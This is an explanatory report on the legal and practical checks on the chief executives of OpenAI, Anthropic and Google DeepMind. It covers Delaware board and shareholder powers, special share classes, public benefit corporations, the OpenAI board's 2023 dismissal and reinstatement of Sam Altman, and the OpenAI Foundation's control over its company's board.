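# Checks on the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

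## How a chief executive can be removed or overruled

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have the largest say in what their organisation trains, what it releases and how much risk it takes. Directors, shareholders, the trustees of a trust and the board of a nonprofit foundation hold legal powers over these executives. The number of people who must agree to use a power varies widely, and very few of the powers are known to have been used against an executive who objected.

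OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs its business through OpenAI Group, a company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Its chief executive is Sam Altman. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of seven co-founders. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet.

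Two executives matter at Google DeepMind: the head of the division and his superior, Sundar Pichai, who is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was its chief executive until August 2026, when he gave up the post. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, would run it and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu did not get a stand-alone chief executive's title (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai can remove him as head of the division, so the checks on Google DeepMind's leadership also depend on who can remove Pichai.

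### Boards, shareholders and share classes

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state where OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a company's board of directors manages its business or directs the people who do. The board acts by majority vote, including when it dismisses the chief executive. The state's plain-language guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, includes hiring and firing executive officers among the board's ordinary business decisions.

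Fewer than half of a company's directors can sometimes dismiss its chief executive. On a board of seven, four directors normally make a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present can decide. A dismissal therefore takes four votes if all seven attend, but only three if four attend. A company can set stricter requirements in its bylaws (its internal rules) or in its charter (the certificate of incorporation, which fixes the classes of shares and who elects which directors). Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, including the chief executive if he or she sits on the board.

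Courts rarely reopen a board's decision to fire or keep a chief executive. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, if directors have met both duties and most of them have no conflict of interest, judges will leave the decision alone even when it turns out badly. The rule protects a board whether it fires a successful chief executive or keeps a reckless one.

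Shareholders cannot fire the chief executive themselves, but they can vote directors out, usually without having to give a reason, and elect others who will do the firing. Director elections are normally held once a year, and the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who want to replace directors sooner may have to wait for the annual meeting unless the charter or bylaws let them call a special one.

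In a Delaware corporation, only shareholders can remove a director; fellow directors cannot. Delaware's Court of Chancery reiterated this rule in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, according to Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation*. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who is also a director, but it cannot take away that person's board seat and vote, so different people may control the two decisions.

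A company's charter can change who elects and removes directors by dividing the shares into classes. The Delaware Code's *Formation* requires the charter to set out the powers of each class, which can include the right to elect some or all of the directors. When a class has that right, only its holders can remove those directors without cause, however much the other shares are worth.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use special shares to separate the power to choose directors from economic ownership. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) attributes that control to a special Class N share, separate from the ordinary stock that makes up the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation could sell the whole stake and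 still choose the board. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors through Class T shares, which the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having no economic rights. Alphabet's founders own a minority of the company but control it because its charter gives some shares more than one vote each.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside it can vote as an owner. OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in December 2015, is that of a "non-stock corporation" (state filings, OpenAI 2017). Such a body has members instead, and if its documents do not say who they are, Delaware law treats whoever has the right to elect the board as the members. Often that is the board itself, so sitting directors choose their own successors, as hospital boards commonly do. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman)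 compares Anthropic's trustees, who also pick their replacements, to hospital boards.

Under this arrangement, investors cannot vote out a board for costing them money. But a poor board can keep choosing its own successors indefinitely, and a board in a dispute cannot claim the support of voters who elected it. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees and investors had no vote, but they pressed for his return and he was back within days.

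### What a public benefit corporation changes

An ordinary company's directors answer to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is also one, but Alphabet is not. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

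Delaware law does not set how much weight directors must give each of these interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported one special rule at OpenAI Group, whose directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. Otherwise, a director's balancing satisfies the law if it is informed and disinterested, and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is so easy to meet that a board could defend either dismissing or keeping a chief executive who put profit ahead of the mission.

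Few people can sue the directors to enforce this balance. Directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so a user, a neighbour of a data centre or a worried scientist has no claim under these provisions. Shareholders can sue only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

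The gap between those two tests is very large for companies of this size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the value of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion. If that was 26% of the company, the whole was worth roughly $540 billion, and 2% of it was worth a little under $11 billion. Only the Foundation, a handful of the largest investors or a big coalition of smaller ones could bring a case. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock has been enough since the company listed. OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a listing, which would lower its threshold to $2 million too.

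Even so, a plaintiff who meets the threshold gets a judge's ruling, under that very forgiving standard, on whether the directors balanced competing interests properly, not a vote on the chief executive. Shareholders are also entitled to a statement, at least every two years, on how the company has promoted its public benefit, though the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws say so. The public benefit form gives directors legal cover to act against an executive, but it gives people outside the boardroom very little power to make them do so.

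### Removing, overruling and advising

Removing a chief executive ends that person's employment in the post, while overruling one reverses or blocks a particular decision and leaves the executive in place. An ordinary board can do both by the same majority, because the business runs under its direction. For example, directors who can fire a chief executive for planning a product launch can also forbid the launch. They can also delegate many of their powers to a committee, even one with a single member.

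Overruling a chief executive seems less disruptive than removing one, because it leaves no vacancy to fill and gives staff less reason to revolt. But directors can stop the release of an AI model only if they hear about it beforehand, whereas they can fire a chief executive over a decision they learned about a month late.

Different people can hold the power to remove a chief executive and the power to overrule one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can overrule Altman by halting a model's release, but that power doesn't let it dismiss him. Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the directors, who could then dismiss Amodei, but the trustees' shares give them no general vote on the company's other business.

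A chief executive can decline advice, however expert or hard to ignore, so an advisory role does not give anyone the power to remove or overrule them. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models and recommends safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The title of chair can mislead, because the chair of a company presides over a board that can fire the chief executive. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind, but he and Pichai describe his role as a strategic one in which he advises Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai.

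### What makes a power real

Charters, bylaws and agreements with state officials usually specify who has the formal power to remove or overrule a chief executive. This is the easiest thing to find out about any check on an executive, and many descriptions of these companies go no further.

A superior acting alone can move the head of a division, but a board needs a majority to remove a chief executive. If a separate group elects the board, a majority of that group must agree before the directors vote. Each extra step adds people whom a determined executive can persuade and gives the executive more time to persuade them.

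A director who owes the seat to the chief executive, or whose wealth is in the company's stock, has reasons to hesitate before removing or overruling the chief executive that are not written in any charter. Under Delaware law, owning shares in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about the many Foundation directors who also sit on the board of OpenAI's business, where the potential profits are very large.

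The law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. This is sensible, since no part-time board could check everything, but it leaves directors dependent on the chief executive they supervise for much of their information. The OpenAI board's stated complaint in 2023 was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

A power counts as tested once its holders have used it against the executive's wishes and the result is known, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI's board tested its power of dismissal in 2023. Its vote to remove the chief executive was valid but was reversed within a week, which showed a limit on the board's power that the bylaws alone would not have revealed.

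A weaker grade covers powers that people have used with the executive's agreement. Such a case shows that the procedure works but gives little evidence of who would win a dispute. The change at Google DeepMind is the obvious example, though an ambiguous one. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his daily duties, and Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role. Nolan mentioned the move alongside a flagship model that was months behind schedule and a series of senior departures, while Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish an executive who leaves just before being forced out from one who wanted to go. Without evidence that Hassabis objected, the change belongs in this grade.

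The lowest grade is for powers that nobody has ever used. These may still matter, because an executive who knows that the board could act may avoid giving it a reason to. The grade can also be wrong because, as Aprill notes, these companies do not have to disclose much about their governance. A dismissal becomes public within hours, but a board that privately talks its chief executive out of a launch may leave no public trace. A power to overrule can therefore be graded as unused even though a board has used it.

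## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman and takes him back

On 16 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They told him the next day, a Friday. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. This is the only known case at the three companies of a board dismissing a chief executive who then fought the decision, so it is the best available evidence of how well the power to dismiss works as a check.

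### Four votes out of six

The directors sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that governed all of OpenAI's activities, including its for-profit business. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out, and the three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Signed the dismissal? | After the settlement of 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
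| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | Chief executive again, but without a board seat until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | No | Back at OpenAI, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Left the board, and left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; chief executive of Quora | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Independent; researcher at Georgetown University | Yes | Left the board |
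| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |

If one of the four directors who removed Altman had instead sided with him and Brockman, a vote of all six would have tied and Altman would have kept his job. Sutskever had wanted a change for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A dismissal became feasible after several directors left in quick succession for different reasons.

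The same four directors also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. They could do this because the nonprofit's board elects its own members. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another.

In the announcement OpenAI (2023) posted that Friday, the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered them in doing their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no other reason for removing him and no example of his lack of candor.

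They did have examples, in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had compiled at the independent directors' request. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to those three directors, using a form of disappearing email. When asked in his deposition why he had not shown it to Altman, he said that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about him.

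The independent directors had their own complaints. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release.

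Besides the board, Brockman and Sutskever together had a check on Altman. He had promised to resign as chief executive if both of them asked him to, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. All three men confirmed the pact, which Brockman described as informal. It was no use in November 2023 because Brockman was on Altman's side.

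### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being removed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and the directors had not consulted it.

The board told Altman he was fired at noon, California time, and published the announcement immediately. By that night Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit too, GeekWire reported. McCauley testified at the Musk trial that she and other directors heard the two men were calling employees and describing the dismissal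 as an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the unvested equity they would give up.

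The directors were looking for another way to keep OpenAI running. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

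By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. It also issued a second, somewhat fuller statement, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Nadella announced the same night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

By then Murati had changed sides, or at least stopped acting for the board. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts between her and Altman from Sunday evening to Monday morning. In one exchange, Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes. The board had made her interim chief executive, and she had apparently used that position to try to reverse its decision to remove Altman.

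On Monday she was the first to sign a letter from OpenAI's staff to the board. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole workforce, signed it within days. They asked for Altman back, threatened to leave for the Microsoft subsidiary, and complained about how the board had carried out the dismissal. Sutskever, who had assembled the case against Altman, changed his mind and signed as well, but the other three directors could still outvote him on what was now a board of four.

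The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A collapse of the company would have put that sale in doubt. The letter does not show how many people signed for this reason, how many out of loyalty and how many because their colleagues had signed. Whatever their motives, Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to carry out.

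Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the events by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### The terms of Altman's return

By Tuesday, four days after the board dismissed Altman, the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman was discussing candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists the names, which became public during Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

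Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" to trust with Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept him, and OpenAI announced the deal that night.

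Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, and the directors won some concessions. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow says the directors who had fired Altman demanded the outside investigation as a condition of leaving. But Altman had helped to choose the people who would judge whether the board had been right to fire him. No document gave him that role, and he had it because he could bring the staff back and the directors couldn't.

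### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The board expressed full confidence in Altman and made him a director again.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the directors had rushed, had not given notice to important stakeholders, had not made a full inquiry and had not let Altman answer their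 concerns. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman, although his conduct did not require it to. A dismissal can be lawful and reasonable without being required. The published summary leaves open whether this one was reasonable.

OpenAI never published a full report of WilmerHale's review, and one may not exist. Farrow says that the firm delivered its findings in oral briefings and that only a press release of about 800 words was made public. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. In a passage that Zvi quotes, a person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the two journalists that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

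Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, oversaw the review. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he could not judge the investigation itself. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reduced 30,000 documents to a few paragraphs.

### Testimony in 2025 and 2026

Musk's lawsuit made much of the missing detail public, because lawyers questioned most of the main participants under oath. They testified two to three years after the events, and several had a reputation or a fortune at risk. Sutskever estimated at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

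Toner told the jury by video that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" rather than one decisive incident (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave a similar account and said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She said her concerns were entirely about management.

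Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said there had been "misunderstandings". Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

Sutskever's evidence is the most awkward for both sides. He confirmed that he had written the memo and thought dismissal was the right response. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he conceded that he had taken important claims from Murati without checking them. The memo also included an allegation about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. Sutskever had heard this third-hand and did not try to verify it. He had not spoken to several people named in the memo as witnesses, saying "it didn't occur to me", and he knew of no other director who had spoken to them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

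However, he did not retract the memo. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one disputed episode, he said no and added that he had learned how important firsthand knowledge was. His support for Altman's return did not mean he had decided that Altman had been honest. He told the jury that he had supported it to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

### Why the decision did not last

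Many observers blame the directors for preparing poorly. Nadella called their handling of the episode "amateur city" and complained that they would not tell him which incidents the word "candid" referred to. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes him saying that the explanation "just didn't sort of suffice" for a partner as close as Microsoft. WilmerHale's criticisms support this view. So does Sutskever's remark that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which would help explain why the board did not prepare for a revolt.

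Better preparation would have been risky, because interviewing more witnesses, warning Microsoft or giving Altman a hearing would have alerted him to the plan. Sutskever believed that Altman could then have stopped it, since the directors had exactly four votes and needed all of them. This explains why they kept the plan secret before Friday noon, but it explains much less well why they stayed silent afterwards, when Altman already knew enough to fight back.

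Some evidence suggests that more explanation would not have been enough. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues" with him. She had supplied many of those reasons herself, yet her name went first on the letter. According to Toner, Murati had wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, and did not grasp that her own support would legitimise it. In testimony that Field reported, Toner said Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors could have asked Murati for a public commitment before they voted. If she had refused, they would have known on Thursday, rather than over the weekend, that they could not count on her support.

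A more pessimistic view is that no board could have held out, however well it prepared. By Friday night employees were promising to resign, and within about a day and a half Microsoft had a company ready to hire them. OpenAI's most valuable asset was the people who knew how to build its models, and they were free to leave. Microsoft had an urgent reason to act, because Nadella thought the "worst outcome" was for them to go to a competitor.

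The staff never carried out their threat to resign, so nobody knows how many would have left. Hiring them would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion and was not Nadella's preferred option. The directors could in principle have waited to see who left, and at least one was prepared to consider it. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled it, that it would be consistent. Her reasoning makes sense for a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But it was a very hard thing to say to staff whose jobs and savings depended on that company, and Sutskever thought it plainly wrong at the time.

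The remaining possibility is that the board misjudged Altman and the staff were right to resist. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal gives this some support, as do the unchecked claims in Sutskever's memo. One of those claims concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that month. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, assumed that the allegation was true and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

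But four people who had worked closely with Altman described similar behaviour under oath, and WilmerHale accepted that the board's stated reason was its real one. WilmerHale also found that safety concerns did not motivate the dismissal, but directors can object to a chief executive misleading them about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. The public evidence supports the claim that the directors had honestly lost trust in Altman and had grounds for it. It doesn't show that every accusation was true, and the evidence that might settle this is in the part of the review that OpenAI did not release.

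Poor preparation is the best-supported explanation for the board's defeat, but it is hard to separate from the power of staff and investors, because the directors failed to prepare the people who could defeat them. If Murati had defended the decision in public, or if Microsoft had agreed to stay neutral, some researchers might have waited for an explanation. If both had refused beforehand, careful directors would probably have concluded that they could not remove Altman, and outsiders would never have heard about it.

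The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The dismissal took effect at once, two other people held his job in the days that followed, and no court, regulator or shareholder overturned the vote. The directors reversed it themselves because they seemed likely to be left running an organisation with almost no staff. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, but to keep him out the directors also needed a successor who would stand by the decision and a funder who would not hire the staff away, and they had neither when they acted.

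## The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board

The nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in 2023 managed all of OpenAI, so it needed only its own vote to remove him. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI split the board's responsibilities between two boards. The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses the directors of OpenAI Group, who oversee the business and can dismiss its chief executive. The Foundation can replace those directors but cannot dismiss Altman itself. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, regretted that the new terms did not let the Foundation appoint or fire the chief executive directly, because the extra layer could matter a great deal when events move fast.

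How much the extra layer matters also depends on who sits on each board, and the two boards have almost the same members.

### The Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N common stock, not through its 26% stake. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to oppose the restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

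The word "sole" applies only to the power to appoint directors. Neither the memorandum nor the summary of Delaware's matching terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power to remove directors as exclusive, although Transformer reported in October 2025 that it was. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, cites a clause in OpenAI Group's charter that lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of nine.

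Investors would find it very hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Suppose every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal. Removal needs two-thirds of all votes, so investors holding about nine-tenths of the remaining 74% would have to support it. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI, and could defeat the attempt by siding with the Foundation. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would name the replacement. Investors could use such a vote to remove Altman from the board, but not to dismiss him as chief executive.

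*Not For Private Gain* focuses less on Altman than on the risk that investors might try to remove directors who put the mission ahead of returns. New share issues could make that easier by diluting the Foundation's 26% stake, though they would not affect its right to appoint directors.

Microsoft's other rights come from its commercial agreement with OpenAI. Under the October 2025 terms, it can use OpenAI's models until 2032, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the new structure, adds that this includes models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have ended Microsoft's access under the previous agreement. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. None of this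 lets Microsoft choose OpenAI's directors or chief executive. It had no such right in November 2023 either, when its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back.

The memorandum also protects the Class N shares from the company's management. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of them, to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, or to sell itself or its material assets. It also needs approval to create shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for one class of stock. So Altman could not give himself the special voting shares that some other technology founders hold unless the Foundation's directors agreed.

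Those directors could also give up the Class N shares. They would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that materially weakened the shares.

Class N shares can protect a chief executive as well as threaten one. Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal primarily to the company, the right to appoint the company's board mainly strengthens those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. A buyer who acquired every ordinary share on the market still could not install a board that wanted a different chief executive.

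### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, counts eleven Foundation directors, all of whom except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. The count is correct. OpenAI listed eight directors before the appointments of summer 2026, and all but Kolter served on both boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince then joined both (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

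| Foundation director | Joined the Foundation's board | Votes on the company's board? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Yes | Chair of both boards; chief executive of the software company Sierra |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before November 2023 | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Between November 2023 and October 2025 | Yes | Independent director |
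| Paul Nakasone | Between November 2023 and October 2025 | Yes | Retired US Army general |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Between November 2023 and October 2025 | Yes | Independent director |
| Nicole Seligman | Between November 2023 and October 2025 | Yes | Independent director |
| Zico Kolter | Between November 2023 and October 2025 | No, observer | Chair of the Safety and Security Committee |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank |
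| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No, observer | AI safety researcher; adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

D'Angelo is the only current director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Taylor joined under the deal that brought Altman back. Later, eight others joined and Altman rejoined. Since March 2024, Altman has had a vote on who joins the Foundation's board.

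In October 2025, Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, and Zvi called the board "essentially captured" by him. Outsiders can't easily test either description. The board approved the restructuring unanimously, but the directors could have done so because they deferred to Altman or because they independently agreed with him.

### Counting the votes

The quickest way to remove Altman is for the company's board to dismiss him. If all nine directors vote and Altman votes for himself, a majority requires five of the other eight to vote for dismissal. Kolter and Christiano can join the board's discussion but cannot vote.

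The longer route starts at the Foundation, where six of the eleven directors must agree to replace members of the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano are both in favour, they still need four of the nine directors who sit on both boards, and those four would be acting against a board they belong to. The Foundation would need to replace only one company director, because those four already provide four of the five votes needed there to dismiss Altman as chief executive. It could replace one of his supporters, or Altman himself, with someone willing to cast the fifth vote.

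The Foundation's power over the board therefore lowers the number of shared directors needed to dismiss Altman from five to four, but only if Kolter and Christiano both agree. If one of them refuses, the Foundation route also needs five shared directors, who could already dismiss Altman through the company's board. These numbers stay the same if Altman recuses himself, because five is still a majority of the remaining eight company directors and six is still a majority of the remaining ten Foundation directors.

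Finding the newcomer would take time and be hard to keep secret. Kolter could not fill the seat while he chairs the safety committee, because the memorandum bars the committee's chair from the company's board. Moving Christiano to the company's board would leave the Foundation without the second separate director that the memorandum requires. In 2023 the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to stop it if he found out, and a search for an outside director would give him more chances to find out.

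The Foundation's power could matter more than the overlap in membership suggests in one situation, when a person who sits on both boards has duties that lead to different decisions. A company director must usually weigh shareholders' returns alongside the mission, except on safety and security, while a Foundation director owes loyalty to the nonprofit and its mission on every subject. The same person could reasonably conclude at the company that a commercially successful chief executive should stay, and at the Foundation that the mission requires a new one.

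A director who sits on both boards could vote to keep the chief executive and then, at the Foundation, have to help replace colleagues on the company's board for voting the same way. That would be uncomfortable, but the law allows it, and it is the best argument for letting the Foundation replace the company's directors even though most of its own directors also sit on the company's board.

### What the memorandum requires of the boards

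The memorandum contains several rules intended to keep the two boards distinct. The chair of the safety committee, Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive whatever information its directors regularly receive. He can therefore learn about the company without relying on Altman to brief him. His committee can also halt a model's release.

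OpenAI also had to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. California's memorandum specified "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Instead, OpenAI recruited Christiano about six weeks before the deadline and kept every existing shared director on both boards. Delaware's version requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, which OpenAI now satisfies. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment also met California's requirement, but calls it the bare minimum.

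A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director's relationships or interests are disqualifying. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the rule has little effect on the board's membership unless the directors judge one another's business interests strictly.

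Only independent directors may sit on three committees of the company's board: Audit and Risk, Compensation, and Nominating and Governance. This excludes Altman from the committees that, if they do their usual work, examine the company's accounts, set executives' pay and consider candidates for the board. But he remains a full member of both boards, and the memorandum has no rule against his voting at the Foundation on who should supervise him at the company. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy might prevent him from doing so.

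Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each of the restructuring terms shortly before Christiano's appointment. The Foundation still held the Class N stock, and OpenAI had not amended the company's charter. But the coalition found no public confirmation of the three committees' existence or membership, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The Foundation had no chief executive of its own, and there was no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

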